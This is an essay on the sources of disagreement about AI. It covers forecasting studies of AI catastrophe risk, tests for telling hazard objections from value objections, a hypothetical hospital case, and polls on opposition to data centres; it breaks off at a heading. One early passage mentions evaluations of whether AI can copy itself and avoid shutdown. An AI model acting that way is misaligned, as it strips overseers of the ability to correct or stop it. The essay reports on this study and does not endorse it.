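In April and May 2023, an earlier project by the Forecasting Research Institute brought together eleven people who were worried about an AI catastrophe and eleven sceptics to try to find the source of their disagreement. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the worried group as specialists recommended by people in the effective altruism movement and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, and the other two were specialists.

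Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and made forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. The main question was how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| | Median before | Median after |
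|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Little of the small change in forecasts came from persuasion. Six worried participants lowered theirs, and three of them attributed this to policymakers and the public paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

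Participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best questions they found was whether METR, which tests AI models, or a similar group would report that an AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

The two groups agreed about more than their headline figures would lead a reader to expect. Both gave AI about a 90% chance of outperforming people at almost all economically useful mental work by 2100. The worried group put the chance of at least one of several terrible outcomes from AI within the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic didn't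 expect this until 2450. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

Someone who would restrict AI if the risk were at least 1% would do so on the worried group's forecast but not on the sceptics'. Yet one sceptic thought the policy should be the same whether the chance of most of humanity dying was 1% or 25%, because both were far too high.

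Koçak and colleagues cite the project as independent evidence that experts' disagreements aren't mainly moral, since months of discussion would have given unstated values a chance to emerge. That argument is fair, but the organisers chose participants for their disagreement about a probability, and did not include a difference in values among the four explanations they set out to test. The project shows that a dispute over forecasts can persist through eight weeks of serious effort, but it is weaker evidence about how many disputes over AI policy are of this kind.

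### A difference in outlook?

Rosenberg and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to broader views of how the world works. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The worried group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to less intelligent ones, as the arrival of humans was to large mammals on most continents. The worried group also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated.

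This supports a rival view, that experts are divided more by philosophical outlook than by facts or values. The Cosmos Institute's *The five philosophical disagreements underneath every AI argument* holds that evidence can't settle questions about futures nobody has seen, so people rely on philosophy, political intuitions or group loyalty. One of its five disagreements is about whether a more capable AI will also have better goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's view is that any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. The opposing argument is that a model trained to predict human writing must learn what people praise and condemn, and so absorbs some human values. According to the Cosmos Institute, people who accept Bostrom's view also tend to want governments to act before harm occurs, though someone could hold either belief without the other.

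*Some "meta-cruxes" for AI x-risk debates*, a forum post that grew out of unfinished doctoral research, suggests a similar list. Some people accept a chain of reasoning as grounds for alarm, while others want an experiment or a proof. Some forecast from the details of the case, and others from what happened in broadly similar cases. People also differ in how much they defer to experts and how much risk they tolerate. The post presents these as impressions, and the Cosmos Institute gives no data for its correlations either.

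The podcast study could easily have missed such differences, because none of its five kinds of premise covers standards of evidence. For example, the investor Marc Andreessen dismissed fears of extinction as untestable and said that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. The models classed the second statement as evaluative, although it is about what to believe rather than what is good. Some of the 11.1% may therefore be disagreements about evidence rather than about values in the ordinary sense. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme doesn't separate disputes about the world from disputes about what counts as a good reason to believe something.

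"Outlook" also covers several different things. One is distrust of long theoretical arguments, which is a view about how to predict the future that a record of past predictions could support or undermine. Another is a high tolerance for risk, which means having a high action threshold, and no track record could show that threshold to be mistaken.

### What forecasters have found since

Forecasters' track records have so far done little to settle the disagreement. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in which specialists and superforecasters debated threats to humanity for four months, and again neither side changed the other's views much. By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reported that both groups had underestimated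 AI progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance to this happening by 2025, and specialists had given 8.6%. But the more accurate short-run forecasters didn't give consistently higher or lower estimates of long-run risk.

Experts and superforecasters have come to agree, at least on timing. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey from April and May 2026 that asked both groups when AI would outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that this happened by 2100. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The groups still differed about some consequences. For example, 68.4% of experts expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, compared with 50.9% of superforecasters.

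Agreement about timing may not do much to resolve the dispute over danger. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. The pace clearly matters, but forecasters also disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act in time. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) similarly found, in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, that experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. Many of the roots of disagreement in the podcast study were also causal.

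Policy preferences are harder to explain by forecasts alone. According to the institute's summary of the economic study, 57.1% of the public but 13.7% of economists supported a government job guarantee. The two groups may disagree about how a guarantee would affect the economy, or about what a society owes people who lose their jobs.

Forecasts may also reflect the forecaster's values, as research on cultural cognition would suggest. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the people in the 2022 tournament who were most convinced of the danger from AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. Hopes and loyalties have more room to influence a forecast for 2100 because nobody can check it soon. But someone who sincerely expects the danger to begin only once AI surpasses people would show the same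 pattern. Values could also help explain the sceptics' low forecasts and the podcast study's finding that guests from industry were less likely to be pessimistic. Industry guests may know more about the technology, may have joined the industry because they were already optimistic, or may have talked themselves into a forecast that suits their employer.

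## How can one tell which kind of objection one is hearing?

A disguised value objection doesn't depend on its hazard claim, so the most direct way to detect one is to ask the objector whether she would still object if the harm were gone. But she may not know the answer, or may not want to give it. Five less direct questions concern how she views similar harms, what measure she wants, whether she would accept payment, how she responds when someone answers her objection, and what she expects to happen. All six questions can mislead, mostly in predictable ways.

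### Removing the harm

The removal test is to ask the person, "Would you still object if this harm were fixed?" If the illustrator who cites electricity use would also reject an image generator that ran on solar power, she has another reason that is enough to keep her opposed. If she would accept it, the electricity is probably what matters to her.

In *Is That Your True Rejection?* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky describes people who dismissed his ideas about superintelligence because he had no doctorate. He suspects that they had rejected the ideas immediately for sounding like science fiction or a cult, that they thought of the missing degree only when someone asked for a reason, and that if he had earned one, they would have asked for a professorship. He compares them with the critics of Eric Drexler, an early advocate of nanotechnology, who told Drexler to supply technical details or come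 back with a doctorate. Drexler spent six years doing both, and Yudkowsky never heard that any of those critics had changed their minds.

The critics may still have meant what they said. One reader of the essay replied that Drexler's book didn't address the questions a chemist would ask, such as how to synthesise the structures it described. A critic who had asked for details could reasonably have found that the book gave the wrong ones.

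Another reader pointed out that a person may not have a single true objection. Suppose a patient scores the benefit of a medical chatbot at 6 and the three harms she sees at 5, 3 and 2. She opposes it because the harms add up to 10. If the company fixes the harm she scored at 3, she will still oppose the chatbot because the other two add up to 7, even though she was sincere about the harm that was fixed. If the company instead fixes the harm she scored at 5, she will accept the chatbot. A questioner therefore needs to ask about removing the harms together as well as one at a time.

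People may also distrust whoever promises the fix. Someone who is asked "What if the company guaranteed your privacy?" and answers "I'd still object" may not believe the guarantee. Similarly, many people who seemed to oppose genetically modified food absolutely did not believe it was safe, even when asked to assume so. It helps to ask whose word the person would accept, and then to repeat the question with that source vouching for the fix.

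Yudkowsky uses "true reason" to mean whatever was decisive when a person first rejected the idea. It is often more useful to know what would change the person's mind now. A woman may recoil from a care robot because she finds it creepy, then read the accident reports and oppose it because of them. If better brakes would change her mind, she is now making a hazard claim, whatever her first reaction was.

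The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) teaches a related two-person method called double crux. A crux is a belief that, if it changed, would change a person's mind about the main question. The two people look for a crux they share, then for a way to check it. For example, two parents who disagree about an AI tutor might find that each would switch sides if they changed their mind about whether pupils who use it do worse in exams taken without it. They can then look for a trial that tested this. If the parent who opposes the tutor can't think of any fact that would change her mind, her objection may be about values, though she may just find the exercise difficult. The method also works badly when people disagree about what counts as evidence, because they will then disagree about the trial too. In *Double Crux*, a chapter for CFAR's handbook, Duncan Sabien labels the material "preliminary/tentative".

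Yudkowsky advises people to ask themselves the removal question first. In his experience, conversations get worse quickly when one person publicly psychoanalyses another. He suggests asking openly whether an objection comes from an intuition or a professional habit, but letting the other person consider more embarrassing possibilities, such as pride, in private.

### Comparing it with other harms

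The comparison test is to ask whether an objector also objects to equal harms from other sources. Someone who doesn't may be more concerned about the source than the harm. Yudkowsky applies this test to the objection that he has no doctorate. He didn't have one when he wrote about human rationality either, and he wonders why people didn't raise the same objection then.

A reader pointed out to him that anyone can try out advice about reasoning and see whether it works, but nobody could do that with his ideas about superintelligence, so it made sense to ask for credentials. The questioner had treated the two cases as equal when they differed in a way that mattered to the objectors, even if they hadn't put it into words.

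Suppose a diagnostic program and a hospital's doctors both miss five cancers in every hundred, and a patient objects only to the program. Her objection may still be about hazard, because different doctors make different mistakes, while a flaw in the program recurs at every hospital that uses it. A second doctor may also notice what the first one missed, whereas running the same program twice may add nothing. The average harm is therefore equal, but the program is more likely to cause a very large harm. If she instead responds to the comparison by saying that she wants someone she can hold responsible, her objection is about values.

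People can also object to a new burden without endorsing old ones. A resident who has lived beside a motorway for twenty years may oppose an airport that would be no louder. She may hate the motorway but think it is too late to do anything about it, and the aircraft would add to the noise she already has. It is fairer to ask whether she would remove the motorway if she could.

### Checking the remedy

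The remedy test is to ask whether the measure a person wants would reduce the harm they name. Suppose a father says that chatbots damage teenagers' mental health, and demands that his daughter's school stop using AI to mark essays. The ban would not reduce the time pupils spend talking to chatbots. He may dislike having a machine judge his daughter's work. To find out, the school could offer something that would address the harm he named, such as help with blocking companion apps, and see whether he still wants the ban.

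Someone who asks a school to ban chatbots may sincerely fear the harm he describes even if the ban would do little to prevent it. He may be wrong about what works, as were the doctors who bled patients for centuries to cure them. He may have asked for the only thing the school can do, just as an American mother who fears radiation from a phone mast has to ask the town to protect the view. Or he may see the ban as a first step towards keeping chatbots away from children altogether.

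A remedy that fits the harm also proves little, because a competent lobbyist who already knows which measure he wants will look for a harm it would reduce.

### Offering payment

The compensation test is whether payment or a share of the gains would settle the objection. If a novelist would let a company train its model on her books in return for royalties, her objection is mainly about distribution. If no sum would be enough, she may be defending a principle.

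Refusals are harder to interpret than they look. In a 1997 paper, the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee reported on Swiss residents' willingness to accept a nuclear waste site nearby. According to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013), 50.8% of 305 residents surveyed were willing without payment, but only 24.6% were willing when the question included an offer of money. In another survey, of 206 residents, willingness fell from 41.0% to 27.4%. The size of the offer made no difference.

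The usual explanation is that payment "crowds out" public spirit. Suppose, with invented figures, that a resident would pay 250 francs to avoid living near the site, but she feels a duty to accept it, and the satisfaction of doing her duty is worth 300 francs to her. She accepts. If someone offers her 100 francs, accepting may start to feel like a sale, and the satisfaction may shrink to 100 francs. The payment and the satisfaction are now worth only 200 francs together, so she refuses. By this reasoning, a large enough payment should persuade her to accept again, but the Swiss residents were no more willing when the offer was larger, at least within the range tested.

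Payment might also alarm people, who may wonder why anyone would pay them to accept something safe. In *Does Financial Compensation Increase the Acceptance of Power Lines?*, Simora, Frondel and Vance (2018) examined both explanations in Germany. They asked about 6,600 households how they would vote in a hypothetical referendum on a power line near their homes, and randomly varied the compensation offered. Without an offer, 66.8% said they would vote in favour. Support was 62.6% when each household would receive €100, €250 or €500 a year, and 65.5% when the money would go to the community, which is too close to 66.8% to count as a difference.

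The researchers then asked people who had voted against the line despite an offer of payment to choose one or more reasons from a list. Only 10% said that the payment was too low. About 54% wanted to protect the landscape, and 37% had taken the offer as a sign that the line would have bad effects. Someone in the last group who turns down the money is acting on a belief about harm, which the offer itself may have given her, so it would be a mistake to take her refusal as a sign of principle.

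The German effect was also much smaller than the Swiss one, and was no longer statistically significant when Simora and colleagues left out city dwellers, whose neighbourhoods are unlikely to get new power lines. Actual votes in Switzerland are another reason not to assume that money repels people. In the village of Wolfenschiessen, 63% voted to host the company that would build and run a waste repository at Wellenberg, according to the paper *Swiss underground L/ILW repository at Wellenberg*. The canton, which had the final say, rejected the repository in June 1995, with 52.5% against. It rejected a smaller test project by a wider margin in 2002, although NEI Magazine reported that the village, which stood to gain financially, was again in favour.

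People who refuse payment may want something else. *Panik, Protest und Paralyse* (Oberholzer-Gee, Frey and colleagues, 1995) surveyed people whom siting decisions might affect and found that choosing a site by a method that involved an auction was unpopular, while a large majority approved of giving authority to the affected community. A resident who turns down 5,000 francs might therefore accept the site if her village had a veto. Such people still care about risk, though. *Fair siting procedures* (Frey and Oberholzer-Gee, 1996) found that willingness to accept a repository depended largely on how risky people thought it was and how they expected it to affect the local economy.

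Accepting payment also does not show that a hazard claim was insincere. A scaffolder who takes extra pay for working at height still believes he could fall.

### Answering one reason after another

The replacement test is to check whether, when someone answers one of your reasons, you replace it with another and keep the same conclusion. If you do, the conclusion may not depend on any of the reasons.

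The best-known evidence for this pattern comes from an unpublished 2000 study by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues. They told 31 American students about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who have sex once on holiday. The siblings use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. An interviewer then argued with the students who condemned them, but the share of students who found the behaviour acceptable rose only from 20% to 32%. Those who objected mentioned inbreeding, then emotional damage, and many ended by saying they knew it was wrong but couldn't explain why. Haidt called this "moral dumbfounding" and argued that people usually feel a moral judgement first and look for reasons afterwards.

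Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, ran similar interviews with 28 students, but also asked whether they believed the story. Twenty-one condemned the siblings, and none changed their minds. Fifteen said they had no strong reason. But all 21 said they couldn't believe there would be no bad consequences for the siblings or the people close to them. Most had stopped mentioning harm after the interviewer said there was none. When the researchers pointed out the inconsistency, most said they had felt pressured or had thought they were supposed to answer as if the story were true.

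The students even gave up reasons that the interviewer hadn't answered. Some had said that the siblings could have harmed themselves. That remains a reason even if no harm resulted, just as driving drunk is wrong even when the driver gets home safely. Seven of the ten students who had appealed to a moral rule against incest later said that they had no strong reason.

In another study by Royzman and colleagues, only 14 of 53 students accepted both that the siblings' behaviour was harmless and that breaking a moral norm for pleasure is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of the 14 had condemned the siblings, and after an interview only one still condemned them without being able to resolve the contradiction. The researchers therefore put the rate of dumbfounding at 1 in 53. This may understate the rate, because the other 39 students still had a reason and so couldn't have been dumbfounded.

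Other researchers continue to find the effect. *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2017) reported rates of 16% and 20% in two studies when counting only people who admitted having no reason. *Just wrong?* (McHugh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found it in Chinese, Indian and mainly Middle Eastern samples. It also criticises Royzman and colleagues for counting people as having a reason if they endorsed one the researchers had supplied, and estimates that half of the people excluded this way should not have been.

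Some people keep a conclusion after running out of reasons, but a listener can easily suspect this of someone who hasn't. An objector who moves from accidents to privacy to jobs may have had three reasons all along, each sufficient on its own. She may also have found the answer about accidents unconvincing and been too polite to say so. A listener can check by asking for all her reasons at the start and, after each answer, asking whether she believes it. A reason she mentions only after the others have failed is more suspect than one she gave at the start.

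### Asking what would count against the claim

The prediction test consists of asking an objector what we would observe if she were wrong. Someone who says that AI tutors harm children's reading should be able to name a reading assessment on which pupils with AI tutors would do as well as other pupils if her claim were false. If she would dismiss every result, she may be defending a value, or her claim may be too vague to check against evidence.

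This test is hardest for people who fear a rare or distant disaster. The two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project could think of little that might happen before 2030 to bring their forecasts much closer, but they weren't being evasive. A person who thinks AI systems will become dangerous only once they surpass people would expect the years before that to look much the same whether or not she was right. It is fair to ask her what would make her slightly more or less worried, but not what would settle the matter.

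People may also name a test in good faith and then distrust the result, like the man who rejected a clean reading from his river. Sincere distrust is easier to tell from excuses if both sides write down beforehand what would count as a fair study. Readily naming a test doesn't prove sincerity, since a company's spokesman can propose one he already knows its product will pass.

### A hospital's diagnostic AI

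Ruth, a hypothetical radiologist, works at a hospital where two radiologists read every breast scan. The board plans to replace one of them with an AI program and may later replace both. Ruth says the program will miss cancers, and she wants the board to ban it.

A board member starts by setting the hazard aside, asking Ruth whether she would still object if a good trial showed that the program missed no more cancers than a radiologist. Ruth would accept the program as one of the two readers. But she would never let it read scans alone, however accurate it was, because she thinks patients are owed a doctor who has looked at their scans and will take responsibility for the result.

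When asked about comparable harms, Ruth produces two old letters of complaint about exhausted colleagues who read scans at the end of night shifts, so missed cancers evidently bother her when people are responsible too. Her proposed ban is less convincing, because the department is short of staff. Scans would wait for weeks, and some cancers would grow in the meantime. When the board member suggests that a radiologist check every scan the program marks as clear, Ruth prefers this to a ban. But she also wants a promise that no radiologist will lose their job, and says she would want it even if job cuts had no effect on patients.

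A guarantee of her job and a share of the savings for the department would settle that complaint, but she wouldn't accept more missed cancers in exchange. When the board member shows her encouraging results from another hospital, she raises patients' privacy and then the worry that trainees will no longer learn to read scans. The privacy objection looks like a replacement, since she had never mentioned it before, but the worry about trainees was in her original letter to the board.

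Finally, she predicts that the number of cancers that appear between screenings will rise over three years, and she agrees in writing to drop her complaint about accuracy if it doesn't.

Ruth has mixed motives. Her letters, her prediction and her willingness to accept a check suggest that she is sincerely worried about missed cancers. She also has an objection about labour, which the guarantee would meet, and one about responsibility, which no accuracy figure would resolve. If the board answered only the claim about cancers, it would leave her other two objections unanswered. If it decided that she was only protecting her job, it might not check whether the program misses cancers.

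### The same questions for supporters

Supporters of AI have to answer the same questions. Suppose the hospital's chief executive says that women will die waiting for results unless the program starts immediately. The board could ask him:

| Test | Question |
|---|---|
| Removal | If we hired enough radiologists to end the delays, would you still want the program? |
| Comparison | Have you pushed as hard to shorten other waits that are just as dangerous, such as the one for surgery? |
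| Remedy | Would faster results lead to faster treatment, or would patients then wait for a surgeon? |
| Compensation | If the government covered the savings we would lose, would you agree to a year's trial first? |
| Replacement | If it turned out that nobody was dying because of the delays, would you argue for the program because it is cheaper? |
| Prediction | What should happen to waiting times and deaths within two years, and what result would make you withdraw the program? |

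His answers can mislead in the same ways as Ruth's. If he would still want the program after the delays ended, he may also believe that it is more accurate than a tired radiologist, which would be a second sufficient reason for wanting it. If he has done little about the wait for surgery, nobody may have offered him a way to shorten it.

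## Is opposition to AI data centres about water, bills or AI itself?

Americans who oppose a data centre near their home mostly give local reasons, such as the water and electricity it will use, the noise, and how little the town will get in return. Only about a fifth bring up AI. Some commentators think these local reasons hide other motives. One essay treats the complaint about water as an attempt to gain moral status, and researchers at the University of Virginia concluded in autumn 2026 that opponents are really judging the AI industry. The evidence mostly supports taking the local reasons at face value, though AI probably also matters to some people who don't mention it.

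### What a data centre uses

A data centre is a building full of computers, which turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. Many data centres get rid of the heat by evaporating water. Those in the United States consumed an estimated 17 billion gallons in 2023, Fortune (2026) reported, three times as much as in 2014. That sounds enormous, but the writer Andy Masley puts the share of all American data centres, including those that have nothing to do with AI, at about 0.2% of the country's freshwater that year. (Masley has run a Washington group in the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about an AI catastrophe, so he isn't an obvious defender of the industry.)

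Masley also found the best-known mistake in the debate. The journalist Karen Hao gave water figures in her bestselling book *Empire of AI* that were a thousand times too high. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, Hao corrected them but kept the chapter's main argument. That could be reasonable. If a data centre were said to use a thousand times as much water as a town but would really use as much as the town, that might still be a good reason to build it somewhere else.

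Electricity is a bigger problem nationally than water. Data centres account for about 4.4% of American electricity consumption, more than twenty times their share of water consumption. Fortune gives a projection of up to 12% of electricity by 2028. *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?* (Clark and Halsey, 2026) observes that operators tend to call worries about water overblown but concede those about electricity.

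### Water is local

A national percentage can't tell a resident whether her well will run dry. In July 2022, one Microsoft data centre in Iowa used 11.5 million gallons of water, or about 370,000 gallons a day. For a city that uses 100 million gallons a day, that would be an extra 0.4%. For a town that uses four million, it would be 9%, and five such data centres would add almost half as much again to the town's demand. (The city and the town are invented.)

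Timing matters too, because evaporative cooling needs the most water in hot weather, when farms and gardens also need it and rivers are low. A data centre with modest average annual water use can therefore strain a dry region's supply in August, while a larger one beside a full lake may cause no problems. In 2026 the governor of Texas announced a moratorium on data centres until state regulators had audited every project. Spotlight PA (2026) reported that the audits would cover water. Such an audit could show whether the hazard claim is true, which the figures of 17 billion gallons and 0.2% cannot.

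### Who pays for the power

The dispute over bills is partly about facts and partly about fairness. Studies cited by Fortune (2026) project that data centres will raise wholesale electricity costs by 6% to 29% by the end of the decade. The wholesale price is what utilities pay for power, and it makes up only part of a household bill, which also covers wires, maintenance and taxes. If it makes up 40% of the bill and everything else stays the same, the bill would rise by about 2% to 12%.

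People often confuse wholesale electricity prices with consumers' bills. A widely repeated figure of 267% was the rise in the wholesale price at one point on the grid, near a New York nuclear plant that had recently closed. CBS News presented it as a rise in consumers' bills, and politicians have repeated the mistake, as Masley points out in an August 2026 review of why people oppose data centres.

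Correcting an estimate of how much a data centre adds to household bills doesn't settle who should pay. Suppose a utility spends $300 million on new lines for one data centre and recovers it by charging a million households $300 each. Someone who can easily afford that may still think it's unfair to subsidise one of the richest companies in the world. If the company pays for the lines instead, both the charge and the unfairness disappear, so if residents then drop their opposition, we can't tell which of the two bothered them.

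### Is the complaint about water a disguise?

Alberto Romero's essay for The Algorithmic Bridge argues that the water issue is "a psychological phenomenon wearing the costume of environmental concern". Romero says that defending water is safe because everyone values it, and that it can also bring status. In some progressive circles, he argues, wealth and professional success have become suspect, so people compete for status by condemning the moral failures of others. Water suits this purpose because it is easier to picture than electricity. He adds that critics tend to imagine that every gallon a data centre uses is taken from someone who is thirsty.

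Romero's main evidence is that critics keep complaining even after they hear that farms and golf courses use far more water, or that many data centres use recycled water. But a critic may think that food is worth the water and a chatbot isn't, which is an objection based on values but not a bid for status. Romero also concedes that Masley's work and Hao's correction may not have had time to spread, so many critics may be unaware of the facts rather than ignoring them.

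In December 2025, Clark and Halsey ran something closer to an experiment, in which they described the Iowa data centre to 2,247 registered voters. A third of them also read that its water would fill 17 Olympic swimming pools or supply seven golf courses for a month, another third read a comparison for its electricity, and the rest read only the raw figures. Over 60% opposed a local data centre, and the comparisons made little difference. But the pool comparison may not have made the water use seem small, and the survey didn't tell voters whether their own area could spare the water.

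The status explanation also doesn't fit the people who attend council meetings in farming counties. Romero had in mind young people, progressive activists and AI ethics advocates, and he may be right about some of them. The University of Virginia National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) found that Republicans and Democrats both use "water" and "power" more than any other words when they explain their opposition. It's hard to see how competition for status among progressives would account for opposition among Republicans.

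Masley agrees with Romero that most of the worry about water is mistaken, but thinks people believe what they say. In his account, trusted news outlets spent years running stories about strange new buildings that used large amounts of water and power, and few reporters put the numbers in context. Readers had no reason to investigate, so they accepted the stories. If this is right, most opponents are making sincere hazard claims, some of them false, and better information could in principle change their minds.

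### What the polls found

Masley's review considers several hidden motives for the opposition and finds little support for them. There is little sign in polls that people oppose data centres to punish technology companies, which should also make them dislike the companies and their other buildings. Only 5% of Americans strongly disapprove of Google and 8% of Amazon, and Amazon's warehouses are among the most popular large buildings that pollsters ask about. Masley attributes the opposition to "object-level local environmental and economic harms", meaning harms people believe the buildings themselves cause. He warns that this conclusion is convenient for him, because he has spent so long correcting claims about data centres, and that he could be quite wrong. The headline version, that bills and noise drive the protests, comes from Tom's Hardware's *Polls reveal local utility hikes and noise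 drive US data center protests*.

The best single source is probably Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. In March 2026, 71% opposed a local data centre, 48% strongly. In April, Gallup asked opponents to explain why in their own words. Water and energy use each came up in 18% of answers, and pollution, including noise, in 16%. About a fifth mentioned the local quality of life, and a similar share mentioned economic costs such as higher bills. Gallup classed 14% of answers as negative views of AI and 13% as specific concerns about it. As Masley notes, Gallup didn't report how many answers fell into both categories, so between 14% and 27% of opponents mentioned AI.

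Many more people cite bills when pollsters supply a list of answers than when they ask an open question. Climate Power (2026), an advocacy group, gave people a list of possible harms, and 64% picked higher utility costs for nearby families. Fortune (2026) reported that in a survey of 6,872 registered voters by Milltown Partners, a public affairs firm, 67% cited rising energy bills and about half were concerned about the local environment. People can care about something that doesn't come to mind first, so neither format is wrong. But a poll with a list can't show that bills led people to oppose data centres.

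A Harvard and MIT poll suggests that opposition often isn't mainly about electricity bills. Stephen Ansolabehere, a political scientist at Harvard, said in Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026) that he was surprised that jobs and growth mattered as much as prices. He also said that people rarely express concern about quality of life clearly. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) concludes that many Americans care most about what a data centre might do to life in their community. That concern covers both hazards, such as a constant hum that can ruin someone's sleep, and values, such as wanting to go on living beside a field.

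In Gallup's polling, 78% of people worried about the quality of the environment opposed a local data centre, as did 52% of those who weren't worried. Among people worried about the cost and availability of energy, 73% were opposed, compared with 65% of those who weren't worried. Opposition is therefore more closely associated with worry about the environment than with worry about energy, but neither worry seems necessary for it. This is only a rough test of whether opposition would remain without those worries, because someone who isn't worried about the environment in general may still fear for a nearby creek.

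### Ten thousand comments

American Sentiment's *America on Data Centers*, a database published in autumn 2026, contains 10,202 public comments from 906 meetings of 417 local governments that year. Prophecy Gov, an AI startup in San Francisco, compiled it, according to Tom's Hardware's *'America hates data centers,' new database reveals*. Of the comments, 90.5% opposed data centres and 7% favoured them. Water came up in 36%, quality of life in 34%, lack of transparency in 33% and AI in 21%. Commenters in counties that had voted heavily Republican opposed data centres at nearly the same rate as those in counties that had voted heavily Democratic, but they mentioned the character of the community over three times as often.

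These figures describe people who attended a meeting, and people without strong feelings mostly stay at home. According to the database's page, comments don't always match national opinion. In national polls, opposition is closer to two thirds than to nine tenths.

Hearings are also poor evidence of people's motives. As with phone masts, people have reason to raise only what officials can act on, and a council has no power over whether chatbots should exist. Wisconsin's utility regulator, for example, heard about costs in two cases where it had asked how much data centres should pay for their power. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, opposes the current terms. Its report *The Data is In* (2026) says that staff and volunteers read all 2,209 comments in one case and 601 in the other, and found wide agreement that technology companies should pay all their own costs.

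The 21% could understate hostility to AI, because it misses people who kept quiet about AI for tactical reasons, or overstate it, because it counts any mention, even by a speaker who only called the building an AI data centre. Gallup's respondents had no council to persuade, and they mentioned AI about as often. If many speakers at the hearings had been hiding hostility to AI for tactical reasons, we would expect Gallup's respondents to have mentioned AI more often than the speakers did.

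An academic study supports the view that concerns are mainly local. Rauh, Reece and Simko (2026), in *Local community opposition to data centers is clear and growing*, searched nearly 150,000 transcripts of local government meetings and found 1,707 that discussed data centres. They used a language model to classify about 10,000 passages by topic, tone and speaker. Land use, electricity, water and other utilities were among the most common topics, while noise and traffic each came up in 10% to 15% of the meetings. AI wasn't on the list of topics, so the study can't show how often people raised it or confirm the figure for AI.

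It does show a split between residents and officials. When only officials spoke about data centres, the share of positive passages was nearly 25 percentage points higher than the share of negative ones. When most of the speakers were members of the public, the negative share was about 60 points higher. Officials may know more about the tax revenue, or they may not live near the data centres.

Supporters' stated reasons need the same caution. In the American Sentiment database, 79% of comments from union workers were in favour, compared with 3% of those from people who described themselves as residents. An electrician who tells the council that a data centre will rescue the town's finances may mostly want the work, though he may also be right about the finances.

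### Compared with a warehouse or a reactor

*The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers* (Cole, 2026) describes the strongest evidence for a wider motive, an experiment by the UVA National Security Institute. The institute asked 809 adults how they would feel about a new facility within ten miles of their home, with the type of facility chosen at random for each person. People liked warehouses best, then nuclear power plants, then data centres, and landfills least. Gallup had also found that people preferred a local nuclear plant to a data centre, even though 53% opposed the nuclear plant.

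People who considered only the danger of an accident would be unlikely to prefer a nuclear plant to a data centre. In written comments, participants judged nuclear plants by their safety, but data centres and warehouses by their effect on the local economy. A third of those asked about a warehouse mentioned jobs, always favourably. Only 15% of those asked about a data centre mentioned jobs, and a fifth of those who did were sceptical. Data centres were also the only facility that people expected to benefit the country more than the state, and the state more than the town. Participants rated data centre developers as the most likely of the four types of developer to break promises or hurt the community to get ahead.

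The UVA National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) concludes that people asked about data centres are "passing judgment on the AI industry at large". Maura Austin, a researcher at the institute, thinks they are "channeling that resistance into data centers" (quoted in Kutner, *UVA study says fears about data centers aren't really about data centers*, 2026).

The experiment doesn't establish that people were reacting to AI itself, because a data centre also differs from a warehouse in its jobs, power, water and noise. Random assignment can't show which of these differences mattered to people. Participants' comments suggest that it was jobs. The objection that a town will bear the burdens while the benefits go elsewhere could also be made to a data centre that stored bank records instead of running AI.

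A better design would describe the same building to all participants, with the same size, water use and number of jobs, but tell half that it trains chatbots and half that it stores hospital files. One of the polls in Masley's review is close to this design. An AI data centre got noticeably less support than a traditional one, so the label seems to reduce support somewhat, but people may also have assumed, correctly, that the AI one would be bigger. In Clark and Halsey's survey, people who used AI often were 20% more supportive of data centres. This also suggests that opinions about AI matter, although frequent users may just have expected to benefit.

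The timing of recent opposition is some evidence that dislike of AI isn't the main cause. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points in 2026, to 61%, while views of AI's effects stayed about the same. Stable views of AI can't by themselves explain a sudden rise in opposition. Masley makes a similar argument from older polls. Dislike of AI could still contribute, because someone who has disliked it since 2023 may have had nothing to vote against until a developer applied for a permit in her county.

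### Naming a price

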